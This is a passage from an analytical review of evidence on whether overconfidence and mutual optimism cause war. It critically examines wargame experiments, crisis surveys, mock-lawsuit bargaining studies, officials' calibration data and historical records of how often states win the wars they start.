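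Comparing attackers only with other players of the same sex leaves weak evidence of a link between confidence and attack. The men's p-value of 0.075 is not far from the usual threshold, and dividing the players into two groups makes any real difference harder to detect. If a quarter of the attackers were women, there were only about a dozen of them, so the women's result is very little evidence either way. A standard method of combining the two p-values, weighted by the number of players, gives about 0.10 if the female attackers were also more confident than other women, and about 0.30 if they were less confident, assuming both tests were two-sided. A link within each sex remains possible, but the experiment did not establish it.

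Factors less visible than sex might also make someone both confident and aggressive, and the team could not rule them out because it measured players' confidence without varying it at random. Narcissism is one plausible factor, since a narcissistic player may predict a high rank out of self-regard and attack because a stubborn opponent feels like an insult. Experience with strategy games could also produce both. The order of events is unclear too, since a player who already intended to attack might have predicted a high rank because they saw a surprise attack as the way to win.

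### Two players in every game

The comparison of 47 attackers with 137 other players treats players individually, although the theory is about pairs, so it leaves out whether one or both players in a game attacked. This can be worked out from the published totals, which fit 92 games with war in 44 of them. Every war starts with at least one unprovoked attack, so 47 attackers in 44 wars means that both players attacked at the same time in three games and one player struck first in the other 41.

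| Players | Number | How the analysis counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Launched an unprovoked attack | 47 | attackers |
| Attacked by their opponent first | 41 | others |
| Played a game without war | 96 | others |

So 30 percent of the comparison group were players whose opponents had attacked them. Some of these may have been planning an attack for the next round. Others may have helped to cause the war. For example, a very confident player might demand nearly all the diamonds and reject every compromise until their opponent gives up on talking and attacks. Overconfidence would have caused this war, in a way close to what Geoffrey Blainey had in mind. But the confident player would count among the 137 who did not launch an unprovoked attack, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

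The two players in a game also influence each other, so their decisions are not independent observations. This matters less for the p-value than for understanding why someone attacked. Players predicted their ranks before the game, so if the experimenters then paired them at random, their predictions were unrelated to their opponents' predictions. But an attack counted as "unprovoked" as long as the opponent had not used violence earlier, even if the opponent had made threats or built up a frightening military. Some of the 47 may therefore have attacked for fear of being attacked first.

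One could test mutual optimism by adding the two players' confidence in each pair and checking whether pairs with higher totals fought more. But sex would complicate the result. Under the rough conversion from ranks to probabilities, the win estimates of two average men would add up to 1.44, those of an average man and woman to 1.25, and those of two average women to 1.07. The theory therefore predicts the most wars between men and the fewest between women, but so does the simpler hypothesis that men attack more, for whatever reason.

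### Why the winner's bonus makes attack sensible

Another difficulty is that fighting had no combined monetary cost for the players. Each player got $20 whatever happened, and only the winner got an extra $10, so a war could wreck both imaginary countries without reducing the total payout. Players might still have cared about their imaginary citizens.

That changes the bargaining problem, because avoiding war produced no gain for the two sides to share. Two leaders who divided the diamonds equally and both grew rich would still be competing for one bonus. Each had to judge whether attacking made them more likely to get it than staying at peace.

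Suppose that players judge the odds perfectly and have no taste for fighting. Their decisions might look like this.

| Chance of the bonus in peace | Chance of the bonus after attacking | Value of peace | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | $3 | $4 | attack |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $5 | $5 | either |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | $7 | $6 | stay at peace |

A player with a 0.30 chance of winning in peace attacks despite expecting to lose the war, because war still gives them a better chance than peace. Their opponent could be a player with a 0.70 chance in peace, since the two players' chances add up to 1 in both peace and war. That opponent would probably win a war but has no reason to start one. The weaker player therefore attacks even though neither player has misjudged their chances.

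Whenever war would change the odds of getting the bonus, it must improve them for one of the players, and that player should attack. The opponent could prevent the attack by giving up enough diamonds to make peace equally attractive, but would gain nothing, because the concession would reduce their own chance of the bonus as much as the war would. If the players do disagree about the odds, even slight mutual optimism rules out a deal, because there is no loss from fighting to offset it.

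The bonus also makes it unclear whether confidence should make a player more or less likely to attack. A player who expects to win a war has more reason to attack, but one who expects to do well at the game in general may expect to get the bonus peacefully, like the player with a 0.70 chance in the table. The players' self-rankings mix these two kinds of confidence. If attackers were more confident than other players of the same sex, that might be because they were thinking mostly about war when they ranked themselves, or because confident people like to take the initiative.

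Losing more fights does not prove that men were overconfident either. A companion article, *Testosterone and Aggression in a Simulated Crisis Game* (McDermott, Johnson and colleagues, 2007), reported that men were much more likely than women to act aggressively and also more likely to lose their fights. We would expect this if men overrated their chances, but a player who is falling behind can also have a good reason to start a war they will probably lose, if they have no other way to win the bonus.

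In 2012, Johnson and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. They wrote that people in a competitive wargame "may have been trying to win", when the researchers wanted to know which policy the players considered most appropriate. Their follow-up used hypothetical crises with no opponent. Another solution would be to keep the opponent and pay both players according to the wealth their countries had left, so that war would cost them real money.

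### Students, officials and real wars

Most of the players were young, and many were students, but experienced officials are probably overconfident too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and shared biases that are common among the public. They improved significantly after two minutes of training. However, the study measured how well they assessed uncertainty, which is different from predicting one's rank in a competition. The officials also did not have to decide whether to attack anyone, so the study does not show whether overconfidence makes people who advise governments more likely to favor war.

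Johnson and colleagues defend laboratory experiments because they let researchers hold factors other than overconfidence constant. Historians have found overconfidence before many wars, but so much else was going on that it is hard to say whether the overconfidence caused anything. This is a good argument for experiments, and the diamond game did give every player the same dispute and an anonymous opponent. But the players still brought their own personalities and expectations, so the 2006 study's evidence on what causes attacks is observational, even though it was collected in a laboratory.

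### The finger-length study and the search for a replication

A second article from the team may not be independent support. In *Finger length ratio (2D:4D) and sex differences in aggression*, McIntyre, Barrett and colleagues (2007) studied unprovoked attacks by 176 players in a simulated wargame. They measured the ratio of index to ring finger length, which some researchers use as a sign of testosterone exposure before birth. Men have a lower ratio on average. Players with lower ratios attacked more, and men attacked more than women even after allowing for the ratio. Highly narcissistic men had more than ten times the odds of attacking.

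These were very probably the same players. All six authors had also worked on the 2006 article, and a later review, *The Male Warrior Hypothesis*, describes McIntyre's game as a dispute between neighboring countries over newly discovered diamond mines. The 176 players could be a subset of the 186 with complete data. The companion article on testosterone also seems to come from the same experiment. Unless someone shows that the players were different, the three articles should count as one experiment.

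In their 2007 article, McIntyre and colleagues tested whether narcissism, self-esteem, perceived stress or a preference for social hierarchy could explain why men attacked more than women, and found no evidence that any of them did. Narcissism therefore seems to matter among men without explaining the difference between men and women. They did not test self-rankings as an explanation, so confidence could still be part of the answer.

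The biological result has not held up well elsewhere. *A Context Dependent Interpretation of Inconsistencies in 2D:4D Findings* summarizes meta-analyses that found only a weak overall relationship between finger ratios and aggression, but suggests that the wargame may have provided the kind of challenge that brings it out. In an experiment by Hilgard and colleagues (2019), reported in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, an accomplice of the experimenters provoked participants and then gave them a chance to behave aggressively, but finger ratios did not predict who would.

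Finger ratios also have no consistent link to overconfidence. Neyse, Bosworth and colleagues (2016), in *Overconfidence, Incentives and Digit Ratio*, asked people to predict their scores on a short reasoning test. Men with low ratios were more overconfident than other men when no money was involved, and less overconfident when it was. Testosterone in adulthood may not explain much either. In a large randomized trial, *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, men who received testosterone were no more willing to take risks or compete than men who received a placebo.

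The main result, that confident players attacked more, has had less scrutiny than the finger measurements. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the diamond game or a reanalysis that adds up the two players' self-rankings to see whether the most optimistic pairs were the ones that fought.

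## Other experiments on human confidence, force and failed bargains

In *Dead Certain*, the follow-up to the diamond game, Johnson and colleagues asked 130 men, most of them students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, how they would handle three imaginary crises as president of the United States. In one, hijackers had forced an airliner bound for Tel Aviv to land in Saudi Arabia. In another, the Taliban were threatening to retake Kabul, and in the third, a newly elected socialist leader in Latin America had nationalized American companies. In each crisis the men could concede, negotiate or use force. After choosing, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely their policy was to succeed.

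In each of the three crises, the researchers gave one point for conceding, two for negotiating and three for using force. They call the total "aggression", but it measures the men's choices rather than a taste for fighting. They included only men to make effects other than sex easier to detect, so differences between men and women, which complicated the diamond game, cannot explain the results.

### Confidence and force in three imaginary crises

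Men who were more confident in their policies tended to have chosen more force. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.19 (p = 0.006). If there were no ties, this would mean that in about 60 percent of pairs of men, the more confident one had also chosen more force. The relationship was weak and varied between crises.

| Crisis | Chose force | Tau between force and confidence | Tau between force and conservatism |
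|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | 41.5% | 0.07 (p = 0.39) | 0.18 (p = 0.022) |
| Afghanistan | 43.1% | 0.17 (p = 0.022) | 0.35 (p < 0.0001) |
| Latin America | 17.1% | 0.18 (p = 0.018) | 0.05 (p = 0.54) |
| All three | 33.9% | 0.19 (p = 0.006) | 0.31 (p < 0.0001) |

General optimism did not predict force (tau −0.06, p = 0.42), so it does not explain why some men chose force. Ideology predicted it better than confidence did. Republicans were also more confident than Democrats, so politics might explain why confidence and force were correlated. The correlation was only 0.04 among Republicans and 0.05 among Democrats, but 0.33 among independents. These groups were small, with only 19 Republicans.

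The researchers also used statistical models to separate the two influences. Confidence still predicted force after they adjusted for ideology and nine personality scores. When they adjusted for party instead, the relationship fell just short of statistical significance, though that model included only 67 men.

### Do costly options require more confidence?

Most people would want to be surer of success before ordering an air strike than before opening talks. If so, those who choose force will be more confident than those who negotiate, even if confidence does not cause people to choose force. Johnson and colleagues call this explanation the "cost hypothesis".

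Suppose each man estimates the chance that force would succeed and the chance that negotiation would. The two estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If the options have equal drawbacks, each man picks the one he thinks more likely to succeed, and average confidence in the chosen option is 0.67 for both force and negotiation. If force has greater drawbacks, and the difference equals a fifth of the value of success, a man will choose force only if he thinks it at least 20 percentage points more likely to work. About a third of the men still choose it, and their average confidence is 0.73, against 0.61 for those who negotiate. This gap doesn't require anyone to be overconfident or enjoy fighting.

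Johnson and colleagues reject the cost hypothesis, partly because conceding or negotiating may have indirect costs as high as those of fighting. This argument is hard to reconcile with their study design, in which they made the military options risky and potentially very costly so that nobody would choose them lightly.

They also argue that the hypothesis cannot explain why Republicans were more confident than Democrats. But it can explain some of the difference. Republicans chose more force, and if choosing force takes more confidence, they should report more confidence on average.

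Their best argument compares Republicans and Democrats who chose the same policy in the same crisis. Republicans were more confident in eight of nine comparisons, although no single difference was significant. Republicans probably were somewhat more confident whatever they chose. But the cost hypothesis is about how confidence differs between options, so comparing people who chose the same option does not test it. A better test would ask everyone to rate all three options, which would show how much more promising force had to look before people chose it.

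The weak correlations within each party are better evidence against the cost hypothesis, since costs should matter to Republicans and Democrats alike. But they are equally good evidence against the idea that confidence leads people to choose force.

Another problem is that the men rated their confidence after choosing a policy, so some may have convinced themselves that their decision was right. Johnson and colleagues reply that this would raise everyone's confidence, whatever they chose. But a man who has just ordered the bombing of mountain passes may feel a greater need to justify himself than one who has proposed a ceasefire. It is also impossible to tell whether the men were overconfident, because the policies were imaginary and had no real probability of success to compare with the ratings.

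### Same evidence, different predictions

Experiments on mock lawsuits come closer to the bargaining model, with a trial in place of war. Two sides bargain, going to trial is costly for both, and each side predicts the outcome if they do.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) reports one of these experiments, in which pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit. Autor (2006) describes the rules in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. One participant played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. They had half an hour to settle. If they failed, the driver had to pay what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material, which was $30,560.

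The half hour consisted of six five-minute rounds. Each round without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. Every $10,000 was worth one real dollar. Unlike the players in the diamond game, the two sides together lost money if they failed to agree. Before negotiating, participants privately predicted the judge's award. They had a reason to be honest, because a prediction within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

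In experiments with this case, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, on average, even though neither side had private information. Rational people with a common prior would have made similar predictions whichever side they were on. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found a similar bias in simulated negotiations where failure led to a costly strike. Each side's idea of a fair outcome favored itself, and giving the negotiators background information about the dispute increased this bias. Sharing information may therefore not bring two sides closer to agreement if each interprets it in its own favor.

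Earlier lawsuit experiments had found that pairs with very different predictions were less likely to settle. This could have been because combative people both read evidence one-sidedly and refuse to compromise. To rule that out, the 1995 experiment varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the case file, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions, just before negotiating. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, so combative people should have been about equally common in both.

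Participants who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias, and they settled more successfully. Babcock and colleagues had expected this because they thought people would find it easier to interpret new information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis controlled for differences in how the two sides saw the case, which suggests that timing affected settlement by changing beliefs.

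### Listing the weaknesses in your own case

Real plaintiffs know which side they are on from the start, so courts cannot copy the 1995 treatment. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a more practical one, using the same lawsuit with 98 business students whose results counted toward their grades. Students in about half the pairs received a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's decision. They then had to list the weaknesses in their own case, without showing the list to their opponents.

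| | Ordinary negotiation | Listed weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle in the ordinary group and one in the other. The bargaining model helps to explain why the gap in predictions mattered. Settling in the first round saved a pair $50,000 in combined legal fees, and this saving fell by $10,000 with each later round. As long as the saving was larger than the gap between their predictions, some settlement was better for both than waiting for the judge.

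With a gap of $21,783, the average in the ordinary group, a settlement that both sides preferred to the judge's decision existed only in the first three rounds. The ten pairs who never settled had an average gap of $41,800, so such a settlement was possible only in the first five minutes. Pairs that did settle had an average gap of $6,562, which made a deal possible until the fifth round.

The smaller gap may not be the only reason that listing weaknesses helped. Babcock and colleagues found that pairs with larger gaps took longer to settle in the ordinary group, but not among those who had listed weaknesses. Yet the gaps varied more in this second group, where the published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about $29,000, compared with $20,000 in the ordinary group. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the pairs who listed weaknesses still disagreed by more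 than the ordinary group's average, but 22 of the 23 pairs settled.

Perhaps the exercise made people less sure of their predictions even when the predictions themselves changed little. That would reduce overprecision, and it could make a cautious person prefer a guaranteed settlement to an uncertain award. The exercise might also have made people more sympathetic to the other side, or led them to guess what the experimenters wanted.

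*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment in which researchers told participants about the bias but did not ask them to list weaknesses. The warning changed neither the bias nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

### Later tests with students and lawyers

The effect of learning one's role early is probably smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role before reading the case again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well hypotheses predict the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider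 the replication a success because the result went in the same direction and participants' biased weighing of legal arguments statistically accounted for it. That description is generous, and the explanation they favor, that tighter laboratory controls shrank the effect, also implies that beliefs may matter less than the original experiment suggested.

Listing weaknesses has also had mixed results. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the exercise on 468 students from twelve American law schools who played lawyers in a personal injury case. It reduced the bias in their predictions of the court's decision, but not in their views of a fair settlement, so a negotiator who correctly expects to lose may still reject an offer that seems unjust. Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers found no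 benefit when they tried the exercise on practicing lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suggested that lawyers with more invested in the outcome may be harder to persuade.

A larger reward for accuracy may not help either. In an experiment that Stark and Milyavsky cite, students playing prosecutors and defense lawyers could earn 100 euros for accurately predicting a court's ruling, but their predictions remained biased, which suggests that they were not merely bluffing.

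Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of about 2,000 California civil cases that went to trial. In 61 percent of cases, the plaintiff did no better at trial than they would have by accepting the defendant's last settlement offer. Defendants did no better than the plaintiff's last offer in 24 percent. These rates did not vary with the lawyers' years of experience. But a bad verdict does not prove bad judgment, because a reasonable decision to go to trial, or to war, can still end badly.

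### When the winner takes everything

The judge in the mock lawsuit could award any amount up to $100,000, whereas war in the simple bargaining model has only two outcomes, which makes overconfidence more dangerous. Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, studied this difference after noticing how often disputes over wills go to trial. In one county, courts had to resolve 40 percent of disputed wills, compared with fewer than 8 percent of other civil cases. American judges can normally only uphold or reject a will, but in many other cases they can choose how much to award.

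In Andreoni and Madoff's model, a court rates the strength of one side's claim from 0 to 1. A judge with discretion awards that side this share of the money. Under winner-take-all rules, the side with the stronger claim gets everything.

Suppose the court is equally likely to rate either side's claim anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, but each side expects its own rating to fall between 0.4 and 0.8. With a discretionary judge, each side expects to get 0.6 of the money, for a total of 1.2. Under winner-take-all rules, each side thinks it has a 0.75 chance of being rated above 0.5 and getting everything, for a total of 1.5. If a trial costs each side 0.15, they can settle as long as the total is no more than 1.3. The same overconfidence therefore leaves room for a deal with a discretionary judge but not under winner-take-all rules. If both sides judged the court accurately, the rule would not affect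 the size of the bargaining range.

Andreoni and Madoff tested this with participants who negotiated over a disputed inheritance in a computer chat room. They were about equally overconfident whether or not the winner took everything, but significantly more pairs failed to agree when the winner did. By the same reasoning, a government that slightly overrates its army may greatly overrate its chance of winning if small differences in strength decide the war.

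How hard a task seems can also affect whether people agree. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, participants produced something together and then bargained over the proceeds. Bargaining failed more than three times as often among pairs who had done an easy task as among pairs who had done a hard one. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people overrate themselves relative to others on easy tasks. When there was a lot of money to divide, however, every pair who had done the easy task reached an agreement, and most split the money equally. Perhaps they had too much to lose by holding out, or perhaps an equal split seemed the obvious answer.

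### How overconfident are national security officials?

Most of these participants were students in unfamiliar roles. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman instead surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four military education programs, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. In most groups, more than 90 percent of those invited took part, so the sample was not limited to people interested in probability. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

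Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did no better when they used words such as "almost certain" instead of numbers, and they were even more overconfident when forecasting events than when judging current facts.

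Friedman scored the officials by squaring the difference between each stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Answering 50 percent every time guarantees a score of 0.25. Answering 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 percent did worse than 0.25. The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge.

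The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who answered one of the same surveys, so seniority did not seem to protect them. Friedman has also found similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). But the officials were giving quick survey answers. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit found the analysts underconfident, so careful work and professional caution may correct some of the bias before advice reaches a leader.

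In the two-minute training, a random group of officials read that earlier participants had been overconfident, saw a graph of the results, and learned that nearly everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for untrained officials (lower is better). Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. On average, the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. They took the survey only once, so no one knows how long the benefit lasted.

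The warning helped these officials but not the mock litigants, probably in part because the officials had no side in the questions they answered. They also received a simple instruction that they could apply to every answer, whereas a litigant who hears that people favor their own side can decide that only the opponent needs the advice.

### Optimism without taking sides

One part of Friedman's survey, in which each official received one of two opposite questions at random, is especially relevant to mutual optimism. For example, some estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each pair of questions should add up to 100 percent, but the total was 110 percent on average and exceeded 100 percent in 244 of 280 pairs. People seem to find it easier to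 think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

If officials in two rival governments each ask "Will we win?", this habit alone could push the sum of their win estimates to about 1.1. An excess of 0.1 would rule out a deal only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting were less than a tenth of the value of what they were fighting over. In most wars, it would have to combine with another source of optimism, such as pride or propaganda, to prevent a deal.

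Training could also do harm if only one side received it. Friedman advises officials to treat likely events as closer to 60 percent than 90, and unlikely ones as closer to 40 percent than 10. Suppose side A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and side B puts its own at 0.1. They agree about the odds and can settle. If only B follows the advice and raises its estimate to 0.4, the estimates sum to 1.3. With fighting costs of 0.1 each, no deal would then satisfy both sides. The advice improves judgments on average, but B's original estimate may have been correct.

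### What changing beliefs can reveal

Random assignment makes it unlikely that politics or temperament explains a result, though either might explain the results in *Dead Certain*. It also shows that the change in belief came before the decision. But the experimenter may still have changed something besides beliefs.

In the 1997 lawsuit experiment, listing weaknesses reduced the average gap in predictions by about $17,000 and the failure rate by about 30 percentage points. It is safe to conclude that the exercise prevented failures, and the smaller gap was plausibly part of the reason. The figures would imply that each extra $1,000 of disagreement makes failure nearly two percentage points more likely only if listing weaknesses affected settlement solely by changing the gap. The pairs who settled despite large gaps suggest that it also helped in some other way.

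Giving people partly random information is a cleaner way to change their confidence. In *Absolute Versus Relative Success*, 298 students earned prizes in pairs and then bargained over an unequal division. The experimenters gave them signals about their relative contributions that could be wrong, so students who had contributed equally could differ in confidence by chance. High confidence helped negotiators do better than their partners but reduced the pair's total earnings. This may help explain why overconfidence persists, since a person who gives it up alone may lose out to a partner who keeps it.

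None of the bargaining experiments let anyone attack. A litigant can refuse an offer but cannot strike first, so fear of a surprise attack plays no part. An experimenter could let players attack and randomly vary the information they get about their armies, or tell them their true odds. *Dead Certain* does not show whether a man who chose force with a confidence of 8 out of 10 would have negotiated if he had felt less sure. Random assignment could not show that for any one man either, but comparing groups could show how much the use of force falls when confidence does.

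## Evidence from past wars and from simulated populations of states

Researchers can't randomly make some governments more confident than others and see which go to war, so those studying whether overconfidence causes real wars have to rely on the historical record. Jervis (1988) agrees with Blainey that excessive military optimism often accompanies the outbreak of war. Other researchers have simulated populations of competing states, mainly to find out how overconfidence could survive if it leads to defeat.

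### Why confidence on the eve of war proves little

Historians write far more about crises that led to war than about those that ended peacefully. Suppose there have been 100 crises, 20 of them led to war, and leaders expected to win in 16 of those 20. This would be evidence that optimism contributes to war only if leaders expected to win in a smaller share of the other 80.

| Optimistic leaders before the 20 wars | Optimistic leaders in the 80 peaceful crises | Chance of war if leaders were optimistic | Chance of war if they were not |
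|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 16 | 50% | 6% |

Optimism makes no difference in the first row but matters a great deal in the second. Someone who studied only the wars could not tell which row was true. The first row is a real possibility because, as Debs notes, leaders routinely express confidence before battle.

Erik Gartzke's 1999 article *War Is in the Error Term* makes a related argument about uncertainty. If governments fight because they are uncertain, they cannot know beforehand whether their crisis will end in war, so some equally uncertain governments must end up at peace. Finding that governments were uncertain before a war therefore does not explain why their crisis led to war and another did not.

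A few researchers have compared crises that led to war with crises that did not. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites case studies in which leaders' confidence was related to whether war broke out. Such comparisons are better evidence, but researchers still have to judge how confident each government was, and they usually know how the crisis ended.

Leaders may exaggerate their confidence to bluff opponents, raise soldiers' morale or win public support. Private letters and cabinet minutes are more reliable evidence of what they believed than speeches, although a general who wants to keep his command may not admit his doubts to colleagues either.

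Hindsight also distorts how people judge past wars. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 soldiers, but they were fighting in mountains that suited their raiding tactics. Fischhoff told some readers that the British had won, others that the Gurkhas had won, and others that the war had ended in stalemate. Readers tended to think the outcome they were given had been likely all along.

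Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication database FORRT, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, including a preregistered study from 2025. But hindsight can mislead even historians who judge probabilities well. After a defeat, they search the archives for warnings that the leader ignored. They look less closely at leaders who ignored similar warnings and won, so defeated leaders may look more reckless than they were.

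### Secret alliances and hidden strength

In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub looked at secret alliances rather than relying on leaders' words. A secret alliance gives a government a reason to expect more success than its opponent thinks likely.

Suppose A, B and any allies they have are equally strong, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Without allies, A and B each have a 0.5 chance. If A has a secret ally, A puts its chance at 0.67 while B still puts its own at 0.5, so their estimates add up to 1.17. If B has a secret ally too, the total is 1.33. With fighting costs of 0.1 each, the two sides could still find a deal if only A had a secret ally, but not if both did. If they revealed their allies, their estimates would again add up to 1.

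Bas and Schub's results fit this reasoning. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Causes of War*, they found that bargaining failed when a state's secret capabilities were greater than its opponent expected, and concluded that mutual optimism was a significant factor in conflict. Secret treaties have an advantage over quotations from leaders as a measure, because a treaty either existed or did not, and governments sign secret treaties in peaceful years as well as before wars.

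The main weakness is that governments do not sign secret alliances at random. A government that expects a war has good reason to look for allies and to hide them, so the danger of war may cause the alliance. An ally may also share the losses and expense of a war, which would make a government more willing to fight even if its estimate of its chance of winning stayed the same.

Even if secret alliances cause wars, optimism may not be the reason. A state with a hidden ally is like the strong B in Slantchev and Tarar's account. B's opponent gambles on a low offer and B refuses it, so the war that follows does not require mutual optimism. The study also provides little evidence about overconfidence, since both governments may be judging correctly from what they know.

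### How often do states win the wars they start?

Lindley and Schildkraut (2005), in *Is War Rational?*, used the results of wars to look for bad judgment. They assumed that states start wars intending to win, so losing a war they started suggests a mistake rather than a sound calculation, and winning suggests the reverse. Their sample was 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They took the outcomes from two standard databases and averaged them where the two disagreed.

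| Period | Wars | Initiator won | Initiator lost | Draw or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815–1900 | 32 | 73% | 20% | 6% |
| 1901–1991 | 47 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 1946–1991 (also counted in the row above) | 23 | 33% | 39% | 28% |

Lindley and Schildkraut concluded that miscalculation and misperception now dominate decisions to go to war, especially because states kept starting wars at a steady rate while their chances of winning fell.

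But more than half of the decline in victories came from wars without a clear winner. Initiators lost 39 percent of their wars after 1945, although Lindley and Schildkraut at one point give a loss rate of 67 percent for this period, and Johnson and colleagues write that initiators lost a majority. A draw may still disappoint a government that expected victory, but some governments are content with one. Many historians think that Egypt's president Anwar Sadat attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not win militarily, hoping that the war would create international pressure to return lost territory. Lindley and Schildkraut reply, correctly, that Sadat would surely have preferred to win, but that does not make his decision a miscalculation.

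More fundamentally, a win rate is evidence of miscalculation only if we know what the initiators expected. Suppose a state has a 0.4 chance of winning a war and would suffer losses worth 0.1 of the prize whether or not it won. War is then worth 0.3 of the prize to it, so it should fight if the best peace on offer gives it 0.2. A group of such states would win only 40 percent of their wars, even though each had judged the odds correctly. Lindley and Schildkraut regard a win rate of one-third as a sign of miscalculation and two-thirds as a sign of good judgment, but the bargaining model supports neither threshold.

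Win rates also leave out victories won without a war. If an attack would obviously succeed, the target may give in, so close contests will make up a larger share of the wars that do happen. A falling win rate could mean that attackers have become more overconfident, or that weak targets have become quicker to concede.

Other scholars have used similar figures to argue the opposite. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita calculated that initiators won 42 of 58 wars (72 percent) between 1815 and 1974, and took this as evidence that wars are purposeful. Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray studied wars involving great powers since 1495 and found that initiators won 74 percent in the nineteenth century and 67 percent in the twentieth, up from a little over half in earlier centuries. The steep recent decline in initiators' success rate therefore depends on including wars between smaller states.

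#### Who started the war?

It is often hard to say which side started a war. One of the databases records Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because it took the first militarized action. To avoid such results, Lindley and Schildkraut usually counted the side that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. But this rule made Egypt, Jordan and Syria the initiators of the Six-Day War of 1967, and Russia the initiator of its 1904 war with Japan, although Israel and Japan attacked first. Both wars therefore count as failures for the initiator, even though the side that attacked first won.

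These choices affect the totals less than one might expect, though they leave the results for individual wars much less certain. In one of the two databases, initiators won 8 of the 23 wars after 1945. If the initiator is instead defined as the side that made the first major attack, the results of five wars change. Israel's wins in 1956 and 1967 and El Salvador's against Honduras in 1969 become wins for the initiator, but the United States in Vietnam and India in Kashmir become initiators that lost, so the total rises only to 9. The decline since the nineteenth century also appears under every coding that Lindley and Schildkraut tried, so it is probably real, whatever its cause.

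#### Misjudging who else will fight

The most suggestive result is that initiators won less often when other countries joined a war after it began. They won about 62 percent of the wars that nobody joined and 37 percent of the 17 that others did. They won 22 percent of the wars in which at least one country joined on the target's side, though there were only nine of these. Initiators with at least three times their target's power won 72 percent of the time if nobody joined and 25 percent if somebody did.

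A leader can therefore be right about the enemy's army and still overestimate the chance of victory by overlooking states that might join the enemy's side. For this reason, Jack Levy's 1983 article *Misperception and the Causes of War* treats misjudging third states as a separate kind of error. The mistake may have been understandable. Lindley and Schildkraut cite older research in which allies came to each other's aid only a quarter of the time, and newer research that puts the figure at about three-quarters. But long and difficult wars give other countries more time to join, so some initiators may have faced new enemies because they were already failing to win.

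### How overconfidence could pay

Overconfidence may have survived both learning and evolution, even if it leads to defeat, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Johnson (2013) gives the example of mistaking a stick for a snake, which is harmless, while mistaking a snake for a stick can be deadly. A bias toward seeing snakes causes more errors but prevents the worst ones.

In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2011) applied this idea to conflict. In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. If neither does, nobody gets it.

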